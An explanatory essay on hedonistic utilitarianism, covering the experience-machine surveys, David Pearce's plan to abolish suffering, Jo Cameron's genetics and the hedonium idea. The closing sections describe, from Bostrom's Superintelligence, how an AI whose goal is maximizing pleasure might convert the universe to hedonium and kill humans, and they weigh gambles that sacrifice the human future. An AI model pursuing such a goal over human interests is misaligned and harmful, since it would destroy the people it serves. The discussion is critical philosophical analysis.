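# Maximizing positive experience: David Pearce's abolitionism, hedonium and the Qualia Research Institute

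## Why some utilitarians value only how experience feels

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, counting everyone's welfare equally, but they disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with getting what one wants, others with a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Jeremy Bentham's older answer was that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, and three modern projects extend that answer. David Pearce, a British philosopher, has argued since 1995 for using biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. Minds would instead be guided by "gradients of bliss", differences between pleasant states and even more pleasant ones. Other utilitarian writers have discussed converting matter into hedonium, which is matter and energy arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The Qualia Research Institute, a small research organisation, studies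 what makes an experience pleasant, and its best-known hypothesis links pleasantness to symmetry.

Pearce's abolitionism, hedonium and the Qualia Research Institute's work all rest on the premise that only how experience feels ultimately matters, and that technology can change it far more than ordinary life does. They differ on whether anyone should maximize pleasure and whether digital computers can feel anything. Most of the arguments for and against the shared premise are older than these projects.

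### Two ways of adding up pleasure and suffering

Valence, which philosophers also call hedonic tone, is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Taking a warm bath and hearing that a friend has recovered both feel good but have little else in common. If pleasure is understood as positive valence, it is this shared good feeling. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that its experiences feel good rather than bad.

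Hedonism leaves open how to weigh pleasure against suffering. Classical utilitarians think we should maximize total pleasure minus total suffering, counting every sentient being equally. Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and some give it absolute priority.

Suppose that valence comes in common units, which is a large assumption. Future A contains 1,000 units of pleasure and 100 of suffering. Future B contains 300 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores A at 900 and B at 290, and prefers A. An absolute negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, and prefers B. Milder negative views multiply suffering by some weight *w* before subtracting it, so they prefer B when 300 − 10*w* is greater than 1,000 − 100*w*, which happens once *w* exceeds about 7.8. The absolute version also ranks an empty universe above both futures,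 because it would contain no suffering. Many philosophers treat that implication as a refutation.

### The argument from introspection

Much of hedonism's appeal comes from the ordinary observation that the badness of agony seems to be part of how it feels. A person in agony doesn't have to work out that it is bad. To hold that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, however, one has to trust a judgement about them. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, concludes that ethics has an observational basis because we can observe basic moral facts in our own experience.

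The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, turns the observation into an argument with three premises:

1. The reliability of a belief-forming process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection, the process of attending to what an experience is like, is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is reliable, on its own, in producing moral beliefs.

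The conclusion is that pleasure is probably the only good thing. (Sinhababu calls this ethical hedonism. It is a claim about everything of moral value, so it reaches further than a claim about what makes a life go well.)

Premise 1 is mostly simple arithmetic. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process has produced are true, and we know nothing else about a given belief from that process, we should give that belief a 95.4% probability of being true.

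To support premise 2, Sinhababu points to introspection's record on non-moral matters. Attending to the experience of a sound reveals that it has a volume, and we would think it bizarre to doubt this. Similarly, attending to pleasure reveals that it is good. Sinhababu compares extending introspection to morality with Galileo's use of the telescope, whose success with distant objects on Earth gave grounds for trusting it about Jupiter's moons. Similar reasoning applies to other people's pleasure. If my sound-experiences have volume, I should expect yours to have it, and if my pleasure is good, I should expect yours to be good.

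Premise 3 rules out rival sources of moral belief as unreliable. Human cultures have disagreed about slavery, the treatment of animals and sexual morality, and many have thought it right to exterminate their neighbours. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so the processes that produced them must produce a great deal of error. Evolution is another reason for doubt, because selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Reasoning cannot correct these errors, because it needs true moral beliefs to start from.

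Hedonists often argue that friendship, knowledge and success seem valuable in themselves because they usually bring pleasure. After a lifetime of this association, people may keep valuing these goods even when the pleasure is gone, much as a miser comes to love money. But the same reasoning could apply to pleasure, which plausibly evolved as a signal that an animal had found food, company or a mate. Hedonists could equally have come to value the signal instead of the things it indicated.

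### Where the argument can be resisted

Pleasure could be good without being the only good. Introspection produces beliefs only about experience, so it would not reveal the value of friendship even if friendship had plenty. The word "only" in the conclusion therefore depends entirely on premise 3. Sinhababu concedes that another reliable process might exist despite the general error, and asks anyone who proposes one to show that it works, perhaps by pointing to true non-moral beliefs that it produces. This demand is fair if the aim is moral knowledge from a process shown to be reliable. But a reader who is less sceptical about ordinary moral judgement has little reason to accept it, and will consider the wrongness of genocide better established than any premise in the argument.

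The comparison with volume also makes Premise 2 look more secure than it is. Volume is a descriptive feature of an experience, whereas "good", in the sense a utilitarian needs, implies that everyone has reason to bring the experience about, that more of it is always better, and that one person's share can outweigh another's. It is hard to see how attending to the taste of a peach could reveal all that. Many philosophers introspect and find only that pleasure feels good and that they usually want it. Their dissent is awkward for Sinhababu, who treats widespread disagreement as a sign of unreliability. He would answer that introspection is reliable in non-moral cases, but the dissenters doubt that this reliability extends to moral ones.

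The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). If the value of pleasure is a further property, distinct from pleasure itself and not part of the natural world, then direct acquaintance with pleasure gives us no access to its value. Sinhababu closes this gap by saying that goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O, because one thing is simpler than two that always coincide. But this appeal to simplicity assumes that we have found no goodness apart from pleasure, so the argument again depends on premise 3.

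Sinhababu offers a separate argument that does not depend on discrediting every rival belief. On this account, to call something good is to say that it should please every possible being capable of moral feeling. "Should" here means that the pleasure would be accurate, since feelings, like visual experiences, represent things and ought to match what they represent. The tastes and cultures of possible beings vary widely, so pleasure has to match something that does not vary with them. Sinhababu proposes that pleasure accurately represents pleasure, because a representation can be accurate by being the same as its object, as a quotation is the same as the words it quotes. The argument is ingenious, but it rests on two large assumptions. The first is that feelings of approval are representations in the way that sight is, and the second is that sameness is what makes them accurate. Someone who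 thinks that hope is accurate when it is directed at a just society will reject the second.

Both arguments also depend on the assumption that there are moral truths people can discover. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who cite the introspective argument in their defence of utilitarianism, share that assumption. Without it, someone can still hold hedonism as a personal commitment, but can no longer infer from a disagreement that the other side has made a mistake.

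### The experience machine

The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to give a person any experiences they like. You could have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head, and you would believe it was really happening. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

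Most people who hear the story say they would refuse. If only the felt quality of experience mattered to how well a life goes, refusing would be a mistake, because the machine offers better experiences, yet it doesn't seem to be a mistake. Nozick concluded that we want to do certain things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. The objection applies to every theory on which welfare depends only on what happens in the mind, and philosophers have often treated it as decisive.

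Even before any experiment, a hedonist can reply that hedonism about value is distinct from motivational hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a claim about what people desire. When people refuse to plug into an experience machine, they show that they want things other than pleasure. Their refusals refute hedonism about value only if those wants are a good guide to what makes a life go well, so their reasons for refusing matter a great deal. Some may worry about leaving their families, or fail to imagine that they would forget having plugged in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats such moral concerns, and overlooking the erasure of memory, as failures of imagination. Others may dislike giving up the life they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias when the preference is unwarranted.

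### Experiments on the machine

One way to test for status quo bias is to present the proposed change as the current situation. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher at Duke University, asked students to imagine learning that they already lived in an experience machine, and to choose between staying connected and leaving for reality. If people usually refuse to plug in because they love reality, most of the students should have chosen to leave.

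The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of students who heard nothing about their real lives chose to leave. That fell to 13% when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and was 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. We can learn little from the prison result, since a person can value reality, but not enough to live in a prison cell for it. In the Monaco case, someone who cares about reality has a reason to leave, and so does a hedonist who expects the artist's life to be more pleasant, yet half the students stayed. Attachment to the life they already had explains this better than either hedonism or caring about reality does.

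But attachment to a life includes attachment to the people in it. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students would lose all their relationships by leaving the machine, whereas Nozick's story treats relationships differently. Smith's own experiments suggested that this difference may have inflated the apparent bias. He also criticized the small samples and the lack of detail about the procedure. It seems to me that larger samples would not answer the objection about relationships, because reluctance to lose one's friends is not obviously a bias.

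In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to build a fairer scenario. Weijers surveyed four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, and gave each student one of seven versions. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Some of them gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that life in the machine would be predictable, when it would seem full of surprises from the inside.

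The revised versions remove such distractions and change who is choosing. In one, the student judges what a stranger called Boris should do, which reduces the influence of the student's attachment to their own life. In another, Boris has already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, so neither option is the status quo. In an earlier run of these two versions, in 2011, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought Boris should connect when he was choosing whether to leave his ordinary life, and 75 of 124 (60%) thought so when he had lived both ways. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

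Across the whole series, the shift towards the machine came to about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions accounted for 16 of them, choosing for a stranger for 12, and neutralising the status quo for the remaining 12. Status quo bias therefore explains some of the shift but probably less than half, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce that bias. Weijers concludes that the fairest scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that locate welfare in the mind. Nozick's thought experiment therefore doesn't decisively refute hedonism, but the results don't establish hedonism either. If pleasure were plainly all that mattered, nearly everyone would be expected to choose the machine once the distortions were gone, yet about 40% of the students in the 2011 run still wanted reality for Boris.

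Some philosophers doubt that surveys of students bear on the question, because trained philosophers may be better at judging thought experiments. Weijers found no significant difference between the philosophy and marketing classes, but first-year students are hardly experts, so this result does little to answer the objection. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations for rejecting the machine, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. Neither risk aversion nor status quo bias explains why three of 24 students chose the real prison over the machine, since comfort and habit both favoured staying in the machine. However, three answers are few enough to be noise.

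## David Pearce's project to abolish suffering

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eliminate unpleasant experience from all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. He argues that pain, anxiety and discontent became widespread because animals that felt them left more descendants, whether or not those animals had good lives. Evolution also gave the brain feedback mechanisms that pull mood back towards a baseline after good fortune, an effect psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce concludes that neither political reform nor personal success can make most people lastingly happy. But because these mechanisms are genetic, people could remove them by learning to rewrite genes.

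### Drugs first, then genes

Pearce expected drugs to be a stopgap. His model was iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. By his account, many of the patients felt exceptionally happy after a few weeks, although most had not been depressed before, and the effect didn't fade with continued use. Iproniazid blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and related chemical messengers. Pearce saw its slow onset as an advantage, because people feel little temptation to binge on a drug that takes weeks to lift their mood.

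He also wanted to alter the brain's dopamine reward system, which he estimated had only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons. Engineers would multiply these cells and weaken the feedback that restrains them, while strengthening serotonin function to support patience and empathy. He noted that simply flooding the brain with dopamine risks something like psychosis. Heritable changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, known as germline changes, would then make the new temperament permanent. Pearce expected parents to choose gene combinations associated with hyperthymia, an uncommon condition in which people are consistently happy without being manic.

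Pearce admitted that some of this neuroscience was "simplistic to the point of parody" and asked readers not to judge the goal by his first blueprint. That request is fair when judging whether the goal is desirable, but less fair when judging whether it is feasible, because the blueprint was his main evidence that the goal could be reached.

The programme covers other animals too, because Pearce thinks the chemistry of suffering is much the same across vertebrates. Factory farming would end once companies could make meat without animals. In the wild, people would limit herbivore numbers with long-acting contraceptives, engineer herbivores to be happy, and stop breeding predators such as lions. Pearce predicted that the last unpleasant experience on Earth, perhaps a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate, would happen well before the year 4000.

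### Gradients of bliss

Rats with electrodes in their reward circuitry will stimulate themselves for days, neglecting food and sleep. Pearce thinks a human equivalent would be a legitimate choice for someone who wanted it, but he rejects it as a model for everyone. A mind at constant maximum pleasure has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Most people also want to be happy about something, such as a friendship or a piece of music. So Pearce proposes that gradients of bliss should guide behavior, as pain and pleasure do now.

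Suppose a woman's mood ranges from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy). Engineers halve every mood score and add 65, which gives her a new range of +40 to +90. Before the change, news that a friend was ill would have taken her from +10 to −40. Now it takes her from +70 to +45. The friend's recovery, which would once have lifted her to +30, now lifts her to +80. She still prefers recovery to illness and still has a reason to drive her friend to hospital, but her worst days feel almost as good as her best days did before.

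The change preserves the order of her preferences, but it halves the gap between any two moods, so she might overlook small setbacks. Scott Alexander's *Profile* of a biotechnology company inspired by Pearce (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes a version that avoids this by moving the whole range up, to between +50 and +150. Pearce claims that behaviour depends on sensitivity to changes in mood, not on its absolute level. This is coherent, but nobody has shown that a brain can respond to a fall to +45 as urgently as it now responds to a fall to −40.

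One might object that the fall to +45 would become the new suffering. Pearce replies that a lesser pleasure needn't be painful, just as the lesser of two pains isn't pleasant. He also thinks happiness doesn't require contrast with misery, since people with lifelong depression suffer without happy memories for comparison. Both replies rely on mood having a real zero point, so that +45 differs from −40 in kind and not just in degree.

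Pearce is a negative utilitarian, yet he wants superhuman bliss rather than a calm, neutral existence. In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), he explained that boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life isn't better count as suffering, and that a sufficiently wonderful life would contain none of them. He also prefers the happier of two futures that contain equal amounts of suffering. The argument about regret supports only enough happiness to prevent regret, which might be very little for a contented mind that never got bored. His preference for the happier future supports far more, but only once there is no suffering left to prevent.

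### Set points and the case of Jo Cameron

A person's hedonic set point is the mood level they tend to return to after good or bad events. Twin studies generally attribute between 30% and 50% of the differences in people's self-reported well-being to genetic differences. This share, called heritability, describes variation across a population, so it doesn't mean that genes fix that share of any one person's mood. Nor does it identify which genes to change, and much of the genetic influence seems to come from a great many variants with tiny effects. Set points can also move, since long unemployment or serious disability can lower well-being for years. Pearce therefore understates how much circumstances matter, although he is right that some people are naturally happier than others.

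A single rare mutation with a large effect would be a much easier target than thousands of small ones, so abolitionists became interested in Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes the removal of a bone at the base of her thumb when she was 66. The operation is normally painful, but she rated her pain afterwards at 0 out of 10, and the only painkiller she received on the ward was paracetamol. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and reported that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her mouth a "pleasant glow". She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words in mid-sentence.

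Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic differences in or near FAAH. This gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. One difference is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Cameron's blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average for four comparison subjects. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, reports some insensitivity to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and appear to feel pain normally.

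In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues then investigated how the deletion could affect a gene it doesn't touch. They cut the same stretch from one of the two chromosome copies in human kidney cells, and FAAH activity fell by about half. The stretch contains a sequence that normally boosts FAAH, and cells missing the stretch also attached more of the chemical tags that silence the gene. Skin cells from Cameron showed low FAAH activity too, but the activity of more than 1,100 other genes also differed at least twofold from that in cells from four healthy women.

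These experiments explain how the deletion lowers FAAH, but it is much less clear that low FAAH explains Cameron's condition. Mice that lack the FAAH gene feel less pain, but they still feel some. Drugs that block the enzyme have failed as painkillers, including one tested on patients with arthritic knees. Another killed a volunteer in a 2016 trial, apparently through effects unrelated to FAAH. Alexander reports that a Twitter user found a few other people with Cameron's combination of mutations in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and that none of them had unusual resistance to pain. This was an informal search, but it fits a wider pattern. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* (2026) tested mutations that earlier research had blamed for causing pain, and found no sign of extra chronic pain among UK Biobank participants who carry them. Those mutations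 are in different genes and were thought to cause pain rather than reduce it, but they show how easily researchers can credit a mutation with whatever was unusual about the patients in whom they first found it.

Even if the genetic explanation is wrong, Cameron's life is evidence for Pearce. She taught children with special needs, married twice, raised two children and reached old age with very little pain or anxiety. However, we can't infer from one life how often the same traits would turn out well. Doctors came across Cameron because she lived long enough to need surgery in her sixties, and someone with similar traits who died of an injury at twelve would probably never have become a case report.

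She did suffer injuries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scottish Woman Doesn't Feel Pain*, she broke her arm when she was eight and told nobody for days, and she has leaned on a hot stove without noticing until she smelled burning flesh. Her hip joint degenerated severely without hurting. Abolitionists and their admirers tend to play this down. Alexander, for example, writes that her wounds heal without scars, but Habib and colleagues found multiple scars on her arms and hands.

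### The Far Out Initiative

Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023 to develop a treatment based on Cameron's biology, with Pearce as its director of bioethics. The company planned to silence FAAH and FAAH-OUT in adults using minicircles, small rings of DNA that would work for a few months and then degrade. It planned to offer the treatment at a clinic on the Caribbean island of Roatán, and also to breed gene-edited livestock that would barely suffer. By April 2024 it had paused the work on minicircles because they probably couldn't deliver the desired effect.

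In May 2026 the company abandoned the whole programme. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026) concedes the delivery problem and the doubts from UK Biobank, and adds two more problems. The drug that failed in arthritis patients had raised anandamide roughly tenfold, far more than the 70% increase in Cameron's blood, so raising anandamide throughout the body evidently isn't enough. Cameron's brain also developed with altered chemistry from the embryo onwards, which no treatment in adulthood can reproduce.

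The developmental argument is a problem for a clinic that treats adults, but it fits Pearce's original plan well. If a happy temperament has to be in place from conception, germline editing is the obvious way to provide it. The company has instead turned to focused ultrasound, which it hopes to aim at four brain circuits that it links to chronic suffering. It was seeking $100,000, mostly to fund its founder's work for about a year. The update includes no results from the new approach.

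Pearce doesn't expect quick results. He told Joy that routine gene therapy to raise mood in adults was decades away at best, that psychiatric drugs had disappointed, and that suffering would last at least several more centuries. He thought germline editing had stalled since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal by producing gene-edited babies. Investment has since resumed. In July 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an American group critical of heritable gene editing, described billionaires investing in embryo editing and media coverage implying that edited babies were close. But nobody has a list of safe edits for happiness.

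### Pain as protection

People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves as children, and according to The Conversation's *The painless woman helps us see how anxiety and fear fit*, they rarely live to adulthood. Pearce accepts that organisms need to detect and respond to damage, but he denies that the response has to feel terrible. He distinguishes nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, from the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies it.

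People with pain asymbolia notice pain but don't find it particularly unpleasant. Alexander points out that this is still dangerous, because a parent has to persuade a small child with the condition to keep its hand off a hot stove. Information about damage is evidently not enough unless something also makes the child care about it. Pearce's answer would be a steep drop in pleasure, say from +80 to +45.

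Cameron is not an example of that, because when she burned herself she seems to have felt no drop and had to rely on her sense of smell to notice. The Conversation notes that her perception of pain from sources other than heat was partly normal, which may have helped protect her. Her low anxiety is better evidence for gradients of bliss than her painless burns are. Until someone finds or creates an animal that reliably avoids injury using only pleasant signals, the objection to removing physical pain stands. It has less force against relieving depression, or pain that continues long after it has served as a warning.

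### Happiness by design

Critics often compare Pearce's future to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where a drug called soma keeps citizens docile. Pearce rejects the comparison. Raising dopamine function tends to make people more motivated and interested in more things, so he expects our descendants to be busier than we are. He also thinks people could keep their values; for example, someone who preferred Mozart before the change could still prefer Mozart afterward.

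He also suspects that we defend emotional pain because we are used to it. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recalls that Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, opposed painless childbirth and called labour pains "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". The comparison is a good reason not to invent purposes for pain. But a woman who gives birth under anaesthetic loses nothing that she values about having a child, whereas grief seems to be part of loving someone who has died. Cameron returned to work the day after her first husband's funeral, explaining that she wasn't cold but had to help the people she still could. Some readers will admire this, and others will feel that something is missing.

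One worry is that success would mean less to people who were going to be happy anyway. Gradients of well-being partly answer this, because finishing a novel would still feel better than abandoning it. They also leave people in contact with the real world, unlike Nozick's experience machine. But they remove the risk of real misery. Anyone who thinks an achievement matters partly because failure would have hurt badly will count that as a loss, though it would be a strange reason to want other people to keep suffering when they fail.

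I think Huxley's novel is more relevant to Pearce's politics than to his psychology. Pearce says he wants to end *involuntary* suffering, yet he told Joy that genes for suffering will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents accept germline editing. In 1995 he suggested that parents who refused gene therapy for a child likely to be depressive might face accusations of child abuse. He also admitted to Joy that keeping one's values is "the homely story I tell a conservative audience", and that he expects a transformation beyond our imagination. Readers who accepted the project because they thought people would keep their values have reason to reconsider.

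### Remaking ecosystems

Gene drives, which Pearce did not foresee in 1995, have made his plans for wild animals more concrete. A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even when it harms survival. Pearce hopes to use gene drives to control wild animals' fertility, end predation and reduce the animals' capacity to suffer. Fast-breeding sea creatures might then lose that capacity before humans do.

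A gene drive's ability to spread through a wild population also makes it dangerous. An edit that dulled fear in one species of fish could spread across an ocean before anyone discovered that the fish no longer fed properly or that their predators had multiplied. Pearce proposes first testing blissful, predator-free ecosystems in closed artificial biospheres, though he says such tests are still wholly theoretical. He also insists that leaving nature alone is a choice that harms animals, because they already starve and die of disease in enormous numbers. That is a strong reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify releasing a drive, since a mistake could increase the suffering the drive was supposed to end.

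### Ending suffering by ending life

If suffering is all that matters, painlessly ending all life would abolish it completely, and probably more easily than rewriting the genes of every species. Pearce accepts much of this argument. He thinks it would have been better if the suffering-filled life that evolution produced had never existed, but he says he has no plan to end it. He replied to Joy that the world has no off switch, so we must act accordingly.

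This reply depends on what is physically possible. If someone did invent a painless switch, Pearce's principle would seem to recommend pressing it. He also argues that negative utilitarianism is less dangerous than classical utilitarianism, which might oblige a superintelligence to destroy a happy civilisation to convert its matter into something happier. That may be a problem for classical utilitarians, but it doesn't solve Pearce's own. His best defence is that abolitionism doesn't need negative utilitarianism, since someone who thinks that existing lives are precious can still want them to contain less misery.

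Pearce has also argued that constitutionally happy people would be less likely to destroy the world, because people who love life want to protect it. This is plausible for anyone who might do it out of despair or hatred. But wars, laboratory accidents and arms races can cause catastrophes that nobody wanted, and fear helps make people careful. Pearce himself describes how euphoric mania can bring grandiose thinking and reckless spending, and Cameron's calm in a road accident could be composure or too little alarm. Without studies of how very happy people handle serious risks to others, the claim is a guess, and such people might be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

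### Whether to work on it

Some people who share Pearce's concern about suffering think working on his project is a mistake. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, gives several reasons in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative* (2016). He expects machines to replace biological life within centuries, which would leave little time for a biological solution to help. Even if they don't, he thinks influencing political and social developments may matter more than speeding up technologies that many rich people already want for themselves. He also considers high-tech rescue of wild animals less plausible than expanding the human activities that already reduce their numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a piece arguing against prioritizing the abolitionist project.

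Pearce would dispute the point about machines, because he denies that digital computers can feel anything. If he is right, a world of machines would contain no suffering, but a biological solution would still have only a few centuries to help anyone. Tomasik's point about rich people applies well to drugs and embryo editing that would make their users happier, but poorly to fish, because no rich customer is waiting to pay for their happiness. The wild-animal part of the project is therefore the most neglected, but also the furthest from working. An altruist with money to spend now would probably do better to fund pain relief for people who can't get it, or campaigns against factory farming, which Pearce also wants to end and which can be ended without genetic engineering.

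## Hedonium: converting matter into pleasure

Pearce wants gradients of bliss so that happy minds still have reasons to act. Hedonium would do nothing except produce as much pleasure as possible, and it might have no memories, plans or senses. Most people find the prospect bleak, but some utilitarians have concluded that turning most of the universe into hedonium would be the best thing that could happen.

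### Shulman's question

The word "utilitronium" is older and refers to matter arranged to maximize whatever a utilitarian theory values. The wiki of LessWrong (2010), an online forum about rationality and AI, had an entry for it by June 2010. The entry linked to another on the "utilitronium shockwave", in which the conversion of matter spreads outwards at close to the speed of light.

The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the narrower word "hedonium" to *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. The forum is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Shulman imagined computer hardware optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and called hardware optimized for pain "dolorium". By default, Shulman expected the best pleasure hardware to produce as many units of pleasure per joule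 as the best pain hardware would produce units of pain.

That may seem wrong, because the worst human pains seem far more intense than the best human pleasures. But the difference could be an accident of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain from burns more strongly than intense pleasure from meals, and engineers could correct the imbalance. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, questions whether such intense pleasures are possible. If animals act mainly to relieve needs, hedonium may feel no better than the perfect contentment of wanting nothing.

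Simon Knutsson (2017) raises a more basic objection: nobody has said what the units are. He asks whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride. We can't answer, because we don't know what one unit of either would be. Philosophers have proposed counting just noticeable differences in pleasure, but if hardware were built to produce enormous numbers of such differences, we might doubt that the count reflected how much pleasure there was. Knutsson adds that even if H does equal D, pain hardware could be cheaper or easier to design.

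Vague units matter much more here than when someone compares a toothache with a week of torture, because the case for hedonium depends on multiplying a supposed quantity of pleasure per joule by most of the matter in the universe.

### Why a utilitarian might want it

The argument begins with the hedonist premise that only pleasure is good in itself. It then assumes that pleasure can be added up impartially, so that a unit of pleasure counts the same whoever has it, and creating a new being that feels it is as good as giving it to someone who already exists. Finally, it assumes that hedonium would yield far more pleasure per joule than human lives do. If these premises are true, the best possible future converts nearly everything into hedonium, and anyone obliged always to bring about the best outcome has to work towards it.

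Shulman and Bostrom offer the most careful support for the efficiency premise, though they discuss digital minds in general and assume that suitably designed ones could be conscious. Such minds wouldn't need houses, food or medicine, and engineers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. There is also no obvious reason why human-sized minds should be the best at turning resources into welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, a vast number of tiny minds would be most efficient, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would be. Shulman and Bostrom also note that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than brains. But doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so most of the gain goes to the individual mind and not to total welfare per joule.

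In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might get as much pleasure as possible from its hardware. It could simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception and language. It could also skip fine neural detail, replace repeated computations with stored answers, and let many minds share most of their machinery. With any of these shortcuts, the AI could fill the universe with hardware that feels nothing if its definition of pleasure is wrong.

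Neither Shulman nor Bostrom recommends converting everything, but some less prominent writers do. The EA Forum post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* calls the shockwave the ultimate goal of utilitarianism and argues that even slightly raising its odds would do more good than almost any other project. One commenter replied that someone who believed this should still work on human survival and better spaceflight, since the technology is centuries away. Another thought that converting 99.999% of the accessible universe would be a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in their ethics.

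In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that classical utilitarians are committed to the shockwave. They can't discount the interests of future beings because those beings are distant in time, so if the shockwave is feasible at all, they must work towards it, even if it is millennia away. He therefore considers classical utilitarianism more dangerous than his own negative utilitarianism, which imposes no further duties once nobody suffers.

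The easiest way to escape the conclusion is to deny impartial addition. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that morality concerns the happiness of existing people and gives us no reason to create new happy ones. On that view, nobody has a duty to create hedonium, and everyone has a duty not to if it would harm existing people. But a strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A milder version would give existing people extra weight but still count others, so the conclusion would depend on whether that weight is larger than hedonium's advantage in efficiency.

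### A gamble with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose that humans using all the reachable resources would produce a future worth 1, and that hedonium made from the same resources would be worth 1,000. Leaving humans 0.01% of the resources would give 0.9999 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 999.9, which is only about 0.01% less than the maximum.

Now suppose that sharing is impossible, and the choice is between a certain human future, worth 1, and a gamble that produces hedonium with probability *p* and otherwise leaves nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 1,000*p*, which is higher than that of the human future once *p* exceeds 0.1%. A classical utilitarian who accepts these figures should therefore give up the human future for a 0.2% chance of hedonium, even with a 99.8% chance of an empty universe.

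The project might also make dolorium by mistake, perhaps through a sign error in the software. If the probability of this is *q* and dolorium is as bad as hedonium is good, as Shulman guesses, the gamble is worth 1,000(*p* − *q*), so *p* − *q* must exceed 0.1% for it to be worth taking. With a 5% chance of hedonium, the gamble fails this test if the chance of dolorium is 4.95% but passes if it is 4.8%, even though that is nearly a one-in-twenty risk of filling the universe with agony. Someone who gives suffering twice the weight of pleasure would reject the gamble in both cases.

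If the future can be shared after all, an all-or-nothing gamble on hedonium has to beat a guaranteed 999.9, which requires a probability of success above 99.99%. The argument is dangerous mainly when people believe they can't share the future.

### Setting a region aside

Several writers have therefore proposed dividing the universe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, and worries that this might turn out to be maximizing pleasure. We would probably all die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. He would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals, and let the other hundred billion or so galaxies be turned into hedonium.

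Shulman and Bostrom later compared three policies for dividing resources: everything for humans, everything for "super-beneficiaries" (beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being), and a split that gives humans 0.01%. If the resources came as a hundred billion equal galaxies, the split would give humans ten million of them, far more than the Milky Way alone. They suggest that ordinary people might find this split at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so enormous.

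Pearce would start the shockwave outside the biosphere, or outside whatever region posthuman civilization occupies. He expects little resistance, since few people would mind if someone converted an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon. Minds inside the protected region would run on gradients of bliss, so intelligent life would survive there, but not human life as it is now. Because Pearce denies that digital computers can feel, his utilitronium could not be the computer hardware that Shulman and Bostrom have in mind.

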